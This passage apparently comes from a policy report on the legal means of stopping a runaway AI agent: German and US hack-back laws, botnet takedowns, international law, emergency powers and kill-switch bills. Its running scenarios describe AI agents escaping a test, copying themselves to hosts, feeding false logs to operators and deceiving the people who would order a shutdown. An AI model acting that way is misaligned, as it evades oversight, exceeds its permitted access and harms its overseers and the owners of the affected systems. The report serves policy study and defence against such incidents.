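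The BKA would have to limit the intrusion to such data as far as possible, and reverse its own changes afterwards unless that would defeat the purpose. The bill sets stricter conditions for private systems, those that people use in their personal lives and that could reveal a lot about them. If entering such a system without consent could let the BKA collect data from it, the BKA would need a court order, and there would have to be an urgent danger, for example to someone's life or to many people's computers. If there were no time to go to court, a senior BKA official could give the order, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. A dental practice's server would probably not count as private in this sense, even though it holds patient records.

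The bill could still leave the 70 German hosts to the police of the 16 federal states, which keep general responsibility for preventing harm from cyberattacks. The BKA may act if a danger is serious and averting it requires working with other countries. The German government gives botnets as the standard example, because stopping the machines in one country achieves little if those elsewhere carry on the attack. But a botnet counts as serious mainly when it threatens many people's systems, and the government has in mind networks that often contain several thousand machines. Seventy hosts may be too few, unless some belong to an organisation such as a hospital or a federal agency.

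Another provision covers dangers where the response could affect Germany's standing with other countries. The government mentions deleting data on attackers' systems abroad. The BKA might therefore have a clearer mandate to enter a command server abroad than to clean the 70 hosts in Germany.

The law also defines a danger by reference to offences such as altering data, which German criminal law punishes only if it is intentional. This resembles the problem with Rule 41 but is probably less serious. German police law is mainly about preventing harm, so a court could well accept that an agent's break-in is a danger even if nobody intended it.

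Most objections are about who would use the powers and who would bear the burden. Bitkom (2026), which represents German technology companies, says the state needs to be able to do more but warns of new security risks and heavy burdens for uninvolved companies. Knauth reports that in the final debate, Steffen Janich of the AfD said companies could not be expected to switch off their systems for long periods. Daniel Baldy of the governing SPD replied that the bill did not provide for long shutdowns and that any order had to be proportionate.

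The think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for expanding the powers of several agencies at once without binding rules for coordination. Grünewald (2026), in *Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung*, proposes giving the BKA provisional responsibility when it is unclear whether an attack is a matter for the police or the military. This would help with a runaway agent, whose origin may be unknown for days. Ruf (2026), in *Germany’s Proposed Hack-Back Powers and Outsourced Surveillance Are Testing Constitutional Limits*, is more concerned that the wider reforms could let intelligence services both conduct surveillance and take action in secret.

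### Retadup: 850,000 infections and one prosecutor

Police have already cleaned machines in other countries without waiting for laws like these. The largest case involved Retadup, a worm that mined cryptocurrency on its victims' computers. Most victims were in Latin America, but most of the command infrastructure was in France.

Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes how the Czech antivirus company found a design flaw in the Retadup worm that would let whoever controlled its command server make it delete itself. In March 2019, Avast proposed to the French gendarmerie that they use the flaw to remove the worm. The gendarmes got a copy of the server's disk from its hosting provider and kept the operation quiet, because the criminals might have sent ransomware to every infected machine if they had noticed. A prosecutor approved the plan in July.

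The gendarmes replaced the command server with their own, and several thousand infected computers contacted it in the first second. The FBI took down the parts of the infrastructure that were in the United States. By the time Avast published its account, the operation had removed more than 850,000 infections. The gendarmerie called the operation a "world-first", according to NDTV.

The stated basis was the French prosecutor's approval, which could authorise the gendarmes to take over a server in France but gave them no authority over computers in Peru or Mexico. France could argue that it never entered those computers, since they contacted a French server and the worm followed its own instructions. That argument is stronger than it would be if the gendarmes had logged in to each machine, and Avast points out that the victims' computers didn't have to run any extra code. But the gendarmes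 still intentionally deleted a program on computers abroad. No Latin American government appears to have publicly approved the operation in advance or protested afterwards.

### Emotet: uninstalling as evidence collection

In January 2021, police from eight countries took over Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. Dutch police put a replacement file on central servers in the Netherlands, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, had the file made so that the computers would report to the police instead of the criminals. On 25 April the file uninstalled Emotet.

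The BKA described the new destination as "an infrastructure created for the seizure of evidence", as quoted in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. By mid-April the BKA had redirected more than 50,000 systems. It also recorded their IP addresses so that internet providers could warn the owners, according to BornCity's *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*.

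Critics in Germany accepted that the takedown succeeded but argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers. They had a point, because redirecting a computer so that it identifies itself may produce evidence, but uninstalling a program three months later mostly protects the owner. In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court had also recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer systems, so the BKA needed a clear legal basis for changing them. The 2026 law provides that basis for similar operations in future.

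The file also reached American computers. The Justice Department said at the time that foreign police, working with the FBI, had placed it on servers in their own countries, intending computers in the United States to download it. Since the FBI had taken part, the United States had little basis to complain that this violated its sovereignty. Some other countries with infected computers had not taken part in the operation, so the cooperation among the eight that did doesn't settle whether it violated their sovereignty.

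### PlugX: letting each country decide

The organizers of the French-led operation against PlugX, a spying program that spread through USB drives, sought consent country by country. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned address that had been used to send the program commands. Over six months, about 2.5 million IP addresses in 170 countries contacted it. Sekoia found that it could command the program to delete itself, but was reluctant to do this on strangers' computers on its own authority, so it offered to let national authorities decide for the machines on their own networks.

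The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation, and the gendarmerie began disinfecting machines with Sekoia in July 2024. Europol passed the offer of disinfection on to other countries. The FBI cleaned American machines through the same IP address, under its own warrants.

This approach is much easier to defend than the Retadup operation because each government could apply its own law and refuse, but it reached far fewer machines. Sekoia later reported that 34 countries had asked for data about their infections, 22 had shown interest in disinfection, and about ten had gone ahead, covering roughly 5,500 IP addresses in total.

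PlugX had been on those computers for years and nobody was controlling it, so the delay did little harm. A runaway agent might have moved to other computers before the second country replied.

### When a state might act without consent

If a country refuses to help or doesn't answer, another state could look to international law for a justification. It would first have to consider sovereignty, and governments disagree about how that applies to computers. France takes one of the strictest positions, declaring in 2019 that entering French systems without permission, or causing effects on French territory through digital means, may violate its sovereignty. France's own Retadup operation would be hard to defend by that standard. Germany thinks negligible effects don't violate sovereignty, while the United Kingdom doubts that sovereignty creates a separate rule against cyber operations.

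*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, also finds the threshold uncertain. It warns that automatic "hack-backs" with effects in other countries would have to make complex legal and factual assessments. A removal tool that followed an agent from host to host would face this problem each time it crossed a border.

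States also have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice applied this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. It also held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the mines without permission, partly to secure evidence. The second ruling would make it harder for a state to justify removing an agent from machines in another country without that country's permission.

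Germany, France and Japan say this duty is binding in cyberspace, but the United States has not accepted that it is. If the duty is binding, it could matter most in arrangement A. Once the US government knew that an American developer's agent was attacking hosts in Germany, it would have to take reasonable steps to stop the agent, such as pressing the developer to end inference. The duty doesn't require a state to succeed, or to know about every compromised television box on its territory.

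A state that ignored this duty might expose itself to countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The state taking them must normally give warning, though it can skip some formalities in an emergency.

Countermeasures are poorly suited to stopping a runaway agent because a state may take them only against another state that has broken international law. A private developer's actions don't normally count as its government's. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) argues that AI agents make attribution harder, partly because thousands of them can act for one person or organisation. But better attribution wouldn't remove this legal limit. In July 2026, investigators correctly traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, and that gave no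 country grounds for countermeasures against the United States.

Even if the United States were responsible, that would not justify entering a computer in Japan as a countermeasure, because Japan would have done nothing wrong. Responsibility would be easier to establish if a government body lost control of the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute tests such agents itself, so the British government could be responsible for one that escaped.

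Necessity doesn't depend on anyone's wrongdoing. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall in international waters. When attempts to save it failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast. The UN's International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. The commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set these conditions:

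- The state must be protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.
- Its action must be the only way to do so.
- The action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states affected, or of the international community.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental risks justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube, because the danger was too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it. A state that enters a foreign machine without first calling that country's contact point would also face the objection that it had other options. It may have to pay for any damage even if its plea succeeds.

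An agent about to shut down hospitals could meet the first condition, but one quietly copying files probably wouldn't. The United States could have trouble meeting the last condition if the agent had escaped from an American developer. The government isn't automatically responsible for the developer's mistake, but its necessity argument would be much weaker if officials had known about the agent and left it running. Japan's government has discussed necessity as a possible justification for neutralising servers abroad, presumably because it can't always show which state is behind an attack.

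### The German, Japanese and unlocated hosts

For the 70 German hosts, the FBI should call the BKA, send it the IP addresses and the tested removal tool, and let German authorities decide what to do. This follows the PlugX model. If the BKA lacked jurisdiction, it could pass the information to the state police, although they would need their own powers to delete anything. German internet providers could warn the owners in the meantime. Germany could also consent to the FBI removing the agent itself. That would resolve the sovereignty problem, but the removal might still break German criminal law.

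Japan's police could neutralise the agent on the 30 hosts in Japan without consulting the foreign minister, but they would still need to show a risk of serious harm. If the agent were using the hosts only to store files, the police might have to rely on the owners' consent instead.

For the countries involved, acting at the same time would matter more than using the same legal basis. But if Germany were ready on Monday and Japan and the United States needed until Thursday, waiting for them would let the agent run on the German machines for three more days.

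Nobody can ask a government for consent to enter the 20 unlocated hosts until it is known which countries they are in. The safest steps are again to close the three hijacked accounts and, under arrangements A and B, to have the agent's inference stopped, because neither step requires entering a foreign machine without permission. The accounts' connection records might also show which governments to ask.

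In arrangement C, any of the 20 machines that held working copies could carry on alone. A state could argue that removing the copies was the only way to stop them, because it had no government to ask for help. But it would struggle to show that removal wouldn't seriously harm another country, since it wouldn't know whether a machine was someone's television box or part of a power station. Temporarily blocking the agent's traffic would be easier to justify than deleting its files, though even that could disconnect something important. If the machine was in a Chinese ministry, then regardless of what the FBI had deleted, China would probably treat the intrusion as espionage.

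## Emergency powers over networks, data centres and electricity

An agent in arrangement C, running from its own copied weights, could spread faster than police can clean machines. A government might then try to cut off something many copies share, such as a network, a data centre or the electricity supply. American law provides little authority for this. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that current law would not let federal or state officials quickly cut the power to an escaped AI system.

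### From monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in a table, with the most precise and least costly at the top. A deployer is a company that puts a model to use, whether or not it built the model. A colocation data centre rents space and power to customers who install their own servers.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
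| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
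| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The Hugging Face incident got as far as the third step, after the first had failed for weeks. An agent could also cause some of these failures itself, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or breaking into the systems that would carry it out.

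The paper's main scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in leased colocation space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The developer can't stop it, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The firm could stop it, but the agent is feeding it false logs that show nothing wrong.

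In this scenario the data centre operator could turn off the firm's servers without cutting power to the whole building, but it might trust its paying customer's assurances and refuse. Colgan and colleagues think a court order would then be the realistic way to force a shutdown, and that cutting power through the grid would be a weak fallback at best.

Grid disconnection is a weak measure partly because data centres are built to keep running without grid power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. Many data centres keep enough fuel on site for a day or two. Some companies also buy power directly from private producers or install their own gas generators, according to the Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration*, so a utility may not control their whole supply.

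A sudden disconnection can also endanger the grid. The Belfer Center describes how a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia in July 2024 made 60 data centres disconnect simultaneously. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts of surplus power, and operators had to make emergency adjustments to keep the failure from spreading. A planned disconnection could be more gradual, but that would give an agent monitoring the facility more time to copy itself elsewhere.

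### What the emergency statutes cover

Congress wrote the statutes that people usually propose for an AI shutdown with other emergencies in mind.

| Statute | Trigger | Who decides | What it reaches | Closest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | For radio, a proclaimed war, disaster or other national emergency; for wires, a state or threat of war | President | Closing or taking over radio stations or wire facilities | Control of radio in the Second World War |
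| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad | President | Transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest | Sanctions on foreign hackers |
| Defense Production Act | A need to promote national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure | President, usually through a department | Priority for certain contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | A 2023 order that made AI developers report on powerful models |
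| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Secretary of Energy | Temporary connections, and the generation and delivery of power | Orders on data centres' backup generators in 2026 |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A grid security emergency, such as a malicious electronic attack | President declares it; Secretary of Energy gives the orders | Emergency measures to protect or restore the grid | No known order |

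Section 706 comes closest to a network kill switch. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. That power requires a war or threat of war, and an American company's escaped agent would not meet that condition. The power over radio also covers other national emergencies. On paper, a president could therefore close mobile phone masts in such an emergency but not the cable that serves a data centre. Closing the masts could cut off ambulance crews and leave the agent online. In arrangement C, even a full disconnection would only keep the copies from spreading.

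The emergency economic powers would fit a case involving a foreign developer, or a foreign criminal renting American servers, better than an accident caused by an American developer. They also exempt personal communications and informational material. In 2020, federal judges relied on those exemptions to block restrictions on TikTok. The government used different powers for its export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026.

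The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. A lawyer could argue that the power to allocate facilities includes giving a data centre's computers to another user, which would displace the agent. No court has accepted that argument, and the operator would still need to know which computers to reassign. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

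Section 202(c) is meant to keep electricity flowing. *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes an order issued under this section for the Campbell power plant in Michigan, although state and federal regulators had found that the area didn't need the plant. The Energy Department evidently reads "emergency" broadly, but even on that reading the section lets it order connections, not disconnections.

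The department has recently applied the section to data centres. During a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright let two grid operators and the utility Duke Energy tell data centres to start their backup generators, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reports similar orders for heat waves. These orders reduce demand on the grid while the data centres keep running, so an agent running in one might be unaffected.

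Section 215A might help if the agent were attacking the grid, as it could be in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. The Energy Department could then argue that disconnecting the data centre was a measure to protect the grid. But the attack has to be "malicious", which is hard to prove if nobody intended it, and the section would not cover an agent that attacked only dental practices.

Texas will probably have the equipment to cut power to a data centre before it has the legal authority to use it against a runaway AI agent. Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers* describes a Texas law that requires regulators to set standards for disconnecting large power users, including data centres. The utility could then turn off a data centre remotely when the grid is short of power, but the law doesn't mention dangerous software.

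A president can't easily fill these gaps by declaring an emergency. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Judges might be more willing to allow a shutdown of a few hours while an agent was attacking hospitals. But a utility's lawyers would have to decide within those hours whether to obey the shutdown order, knowing that the data centre's customers could sue.

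The FBI can act more quickly, and without involving the grid, by using an ordinary search warrant to enter a known data centre and take the servers. It did this in Reston, Virginia, in June 2011, and the hosting company said agents interested in one client had taken servers used by dozens. But if the break-in was an accident, the FBI might again lack grounds for a warrant.

### Clearer powers in Britain and the European Union

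British ministers have broader powers than American officials. Under the Communications Act 2003, a minister can order Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security. This power may not cover an ordinary data centre.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers more. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the government can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, which could include ordering a utility to disconnect a building. The emergency doesn't have to involve a war or a culprit, but the need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the measure must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No British government appears to have used this power. In September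 2026 the government rejected calls for a specific AI kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*), but these older powers remain.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. Because this power covers products on the market, it probably would not have reached OpenAI's unreleased research model. A recall also does not affect copies on other people's computers. The shutdown orders in Germany's new cyber law are more useful because they are directed at whoever operates the dangerous system.

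### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal for a shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. The order could require a company to stop inference, suspend particular accounts or shut down the whole system, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, which would help investigators.

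The power would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that they offer to others and that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. One of these incidents would have to have occurred:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
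- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last condition is very broad and covers much of what the 2026 agents did, but the bill excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could reply that the break-in itself happened outside the test, and that seems right, but a bill prompted by such incidents should not leave the point open to dispute.

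The bill would not solve the problem in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. The mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn too little for the Act to apply. The developer would be covered but has no means of stopping the agent, and the bill gives the government no power over data centres or utilities as such. It also could not be used against a stranger's computer running an open-weight model. Colgan and colleagues observe that current proposals concentrate on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

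A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might still find it cheaper to disobey. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that takes time. DW also objects that the Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The requirement to build and maintain a shutdown mechanism may therefore matter more than the emergency power. Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office point out that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down.

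### California's proposal

California may act before Congress does. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived the kill switch from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). On 18 November his administration recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would also need independently verified plans for shutting down their models.

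Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system. In July OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, so it wasn't refusing to stop them. Another recommendation, to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, might have helped more, provided OpenAI's staff had recognised their early alerts as critical.

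These are only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". A California law could bind the many developers based there, but the state would struggle to enforce an order against a data centre in Virginia.

### Abuse, mistakes and other people's servers

A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes, or to silence people. In January 2011, Egypt's government had internet providers disconnect most of the country for about five days during mass protests. The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower, but its safeguards mostly come after the shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The model would stay off in the meantime. The company could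 also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. A better design would let the department act at once but require a judge's approval within a day or two, much as Germany's law does for some urgent intrusions.

Officials could also be wrong about what is happening. A criminal might forge evidence of a runaway agent to get a rival's service shut down, or to deprive defenders of the AI they use to investigate attacks. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), an article in Lawfare, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it turns off and when it is justified.

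The third objection is that a shutdown could harm other users. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that it could disrupt the daily operations of organisations around the world. If the agent shares a building with a hospital's record system, cutting the building's power could harm patients before it stopped the agent. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It must also consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier model.

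The harm an order causes depends heavily on how precise it is. In *AI Kill Switches*, a piece for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that operators can disconnect anything from a single chip to an entire data centre. They recommend finding the least disruptive measure that would stop the incident, then finding out who controls it. This takes time, but operators can do some of the work in advance. For example, a data centre could keep an up-to-date list of which customers use which racks, and which racks support a hospital.

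### Scattered hosts and concentrated inference

A power cut would be close to useless against the 300 hosts in the running example. Officials would need an address for each of the 180 American machines, and with those addresses they could ask internet providers to disconnect the machines without cutting anyone's electricity. To be sure of catching the 20 unlocated hosts, the government would have to black out whole countries. The agent's files would also survive on disk, and its programs might restart when the power came back.

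A facility shutdown makes more sense if most of the hosts can't run the model. Suppose the agent uses a large model that only 12 of the 300 hosts can run, and the other 288 send their requests to those 12. Ten of the 12 are rented servers in one Virginia data centre. If the operator turned off those ten, the agent would lose five-sixths of its inference capacity, and the data centre's other customers might not notice. If the two remaining copies could double every three days, the agent would need about eight days to get back to 12, assuming it could find enough suitable machines. The police could use that time to look for the other two machines.

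## The dispute over letting private defenders hack back

A private security company might find those last two machines before the police do, but it would probably commit a crime by entering them without the owners' permission. Some politicians want to change that, and a few lawyers think the law already gives victims of hacking more freedom.

### Three lawyers on what the CFAA allows

*The Hackback Debate* (Baker, Kerr and Volokh, 2012), a collection of blog posts, contains the full exchange between Stewart Baker and Orin Kerr. Baker began by describing how student interns at a security company found many security holes in the tools hackers use to control other people's computers. A victim could use those holes to follow an intruder back to the command server, and might find the stolen files there, along with clues to the intruder's identity and records of hundreds of other victims. With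 a runaway agent, those records could reveal hosts that nobody has located.

In *The Legality of Counterhacking*, Baker argues that victims have rights in their stolen data, citing a CFAA definition that refers to information a person is not "entitled" to obtain. Baker compares these rights to rights on land, where visitors, police and people chasing thieves may have different rights to the same property. Courts also read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Baker would therefore let a victim take a limited look inside even an innocent person's compromised machine, but not damage it.

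Kerr replied that the statute protects computers, whoever owns the data on them. He argued that you can't break into a neighbour's house to get back a baseball glove the neighbour borrowed. He added that Baker's theory might also let copyright holders search the computer of anyone they suspected of piracy. Baker answered that courts could require probable cause and treat a stolen song differently from a spying campaign. Kerr thought Congress, not the courts, should write such rules.

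*Van Buren* has since made Baker's reading harder to defend. The Supreme Court tied "entitled" to the access a person already has to the computer, which leaves little room for an entitlement based on owning the data. If Baker were right, though, a developer in arrangement C might claim a right to retrieve its copied weights from compromised hosts. A judge might be unsympathetic, since the developer's own agent put the weights there.

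Eugene Volokh argued in the second exchange in *The Hackback Debate* that the CFAA doesn't rule out a defence for people protecting their property just because it doesn't mention one. The federal assault statute doesn't mention self-defence either, but courts allow it. They have even excused convicted felons who picked up a gun to stop an imminent deadly attack.

Kerr doubted this because Congress had exempted police and intelligence agencies from the CFAA but not victims. A quick search found only about 30 federal cases on defence of property, nearly all about physical assaults. Volokh replied that federal prosecutors rarely charge someone for punching a person to save a briefcase, so the lack of cases proves little. Kerr acknowledged that both were guessing what a court would do.

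Volokh also saw reasons to prohibit hacking back. A hijacked computer might belong to a hospital or an emergency call centre, and the defender might not be able to tell. Kerr's main practical worry was what he called the "bankshot" attack, in which someone routes an attack through a computer they want harmed and waits for the victims to strike back at it. An AI agent that expected retaliation could use the same tactic.

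### Bills that would change the law

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced a bill to allow some hacking back in 2017 and again in 2019. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the second version as dead after it went to a subcommittee. According to eWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers File Bill to Enable Businesses to Pursue Cyber Criminals*, an analysis from Graves' office claimed that skilled defenders were already using mostly illegal techniques. It is hard to know how common this is. Steptoe's *Taking the Offense to Defend Networks* says an earlier report of companies retaliating gave no examples.

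The 2019 bill, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), would have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defence to prosecution under the CFAA. They could have entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack on their own network or study the attacker's methods. They would first have had to notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice, but they would not have needed its approval. In the notice, they would have had to explain how they planned to preserve evidence and avoid damaging other people's computers.

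The defence would have expired after two years, and it would not have stopped anyone from suing. It excluded several kinds of conduct, including destroying other people's data and threatening public safety. The bill called a computer that the attacker used but didn't own an "intermediary computer". Defenders could do some reconnaissance on one, but they couldn't intentionally gain remote access to it. All 300 hosts in the running example are intermediary computers, so the bill would not have let a volunteer clean any of them.

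The bill might, however, have let a victim enter the developer's servers. It defined an attacker as the person or entity that is the source of the intrusion, without requiring intent. Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI fit this definition.

A separate provision would have settled the problem with canary tokens by letting them keep reporting after a thief copied the file, as long as they didn't damage the thief's computer or open a way into it.

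A more recent bill, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels. The Constitution still lets Congress grant them. Under the bill, the president could commission private parties to seize people and property outside the United States. The targets would be members of criminal enterprises, or their conspirators, whom the president determined to be responsible for "an act of aggression against the United States". A foreign government can count as a criminal enterprise under the bill, so a licensed company could end up attacking a state.

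David Schweikert, the sponsor of H.R. 4988, argues that current tools are failing to keep pace with foreign scam syndicates (Office of Congressman David Schweikert, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act*, 2025). PolicySoup's *H.R. 4988 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

### The 2026 strategy and memorandum

The Trump administration has pursued a similar aim without waiting for Congress. Its national cyber strategy, released on 6 March 2026, promised to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks. But Raghavan and colleagues report that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wasn't asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

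Five months later, it created a programme for that. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, covers two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer to collect information. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data.

Only American companies that have passed vetting and signed a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security may take part. The departments can require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Two directors, one from each department, oversee the programme and must approve every operation in writing. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

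Under this programme, a victim can't strike back on its own, but it can give what it knows about an attack to a participating company, which may then propose an operation. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) consider the arrangement closer to defence contracting than to earlier hack-back proposals.

A memorandum can't amend the CFAA, so the programme relies on the Act's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has directly ruled on whether this exemption protects a private company working for the government. The memorandum also doesn't protect companies from prosecution under state or foreign law.

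The operating procedures were due by 11 October. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that payment and legal protections for the companies were still unresolved.

### Whether the programme could reach a runaway agent

The memorandum allows operations against "any foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime" against the United States, its people or its interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. An American developer isn't foreign, its agent isn't a group, and an accidental break-in may not be a crime. A participating company that unintentionally reached a computer in the United States would also have to stop and report the access.

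The memorandum anticipates some operations directed at Americans, because it requires any necessary court approval for them. But the procedures must also ensure that operations target only foreign criminal groups, so a Californian developer wouldn't be a valid target even with a court's approval.

An agent that foreign criminals had launched and lost control of would fit much better. It is less clear whether a foreign developer's accident would fit. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, noted that the memorandum sets no clear limits on which crimes count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Officials might also mistake an American developer's agent for foreign hackers and approve an operation before anyone identified the developer.

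The table applies the three proposals to the running example, assuming that the developer and its servers are American.

| Proposal | The 180 American hosts | The 70 German hosts | The developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act (2019) | No remote access, because they are intermediary computers | The same, and German law would still apply | Possibly, if the victim notified the FBI first |
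| Marque bill (2025) | No, because it covers only seizures abroad | No, unless the owners belonged to or conspired with a criminal enterprise | No |
| Presidential memorandum (2026) | No; a company that reached one by mistake would have to stop | Only if a foreign criminal group was behind the agent | No |

### Speed, skill and too few police

Speed is the best argument for private action. *From Chaos to Capability*, a paper by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus based on a meeting of 30 experts, argues that the government is slow to hear about opportunities, approve action and carry it out. Civil court orders can also take too long. In one 2025 case, Microsoft got its order two days after filing, and the paper estimates that the whole process took four or five days. By comparison, OpenAI's agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

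Government supervision could use up much of the time saved by letting private companies hack back. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told its panel that giving companies more freedom makes them more likely to interfere with government operations, but that checking for conflicts slows everyone down. A company acting alone would be faster, but it might alert an agent that the FBI was planning to remove from every host at once.

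Companies may also notice things that officials miss. In 2025 a criminal installed a free trial of a security product from the company Huntress, which let the company's analysts study how the criminal worked. Jason Kikta, another panellist, called it "farcical" to think that private companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency. Kikta may be right about foreign spies, but the agency had no obvious reason to be watching a test at OpenAI.

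The 2019 bill also included the complaint that the Justice Department had prosecuted only 165 computer fraud cases in 2017. That number measures how often the government punishes hackers, not how well it can stop them. Baker made a better version of the argument, doubting that the government had enough skilled people to wait inside the networks of America's 500 largest companies, or that the companies would want them there.

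The companies best placed to help may not want to hack back. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus expect large technology firms to oppose it because they don't want anyone exploiting flaws in their products. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at companies able to act at scale will accept the poorly defined legal and operational risks.

### Mistakes, bystanders and retaliation

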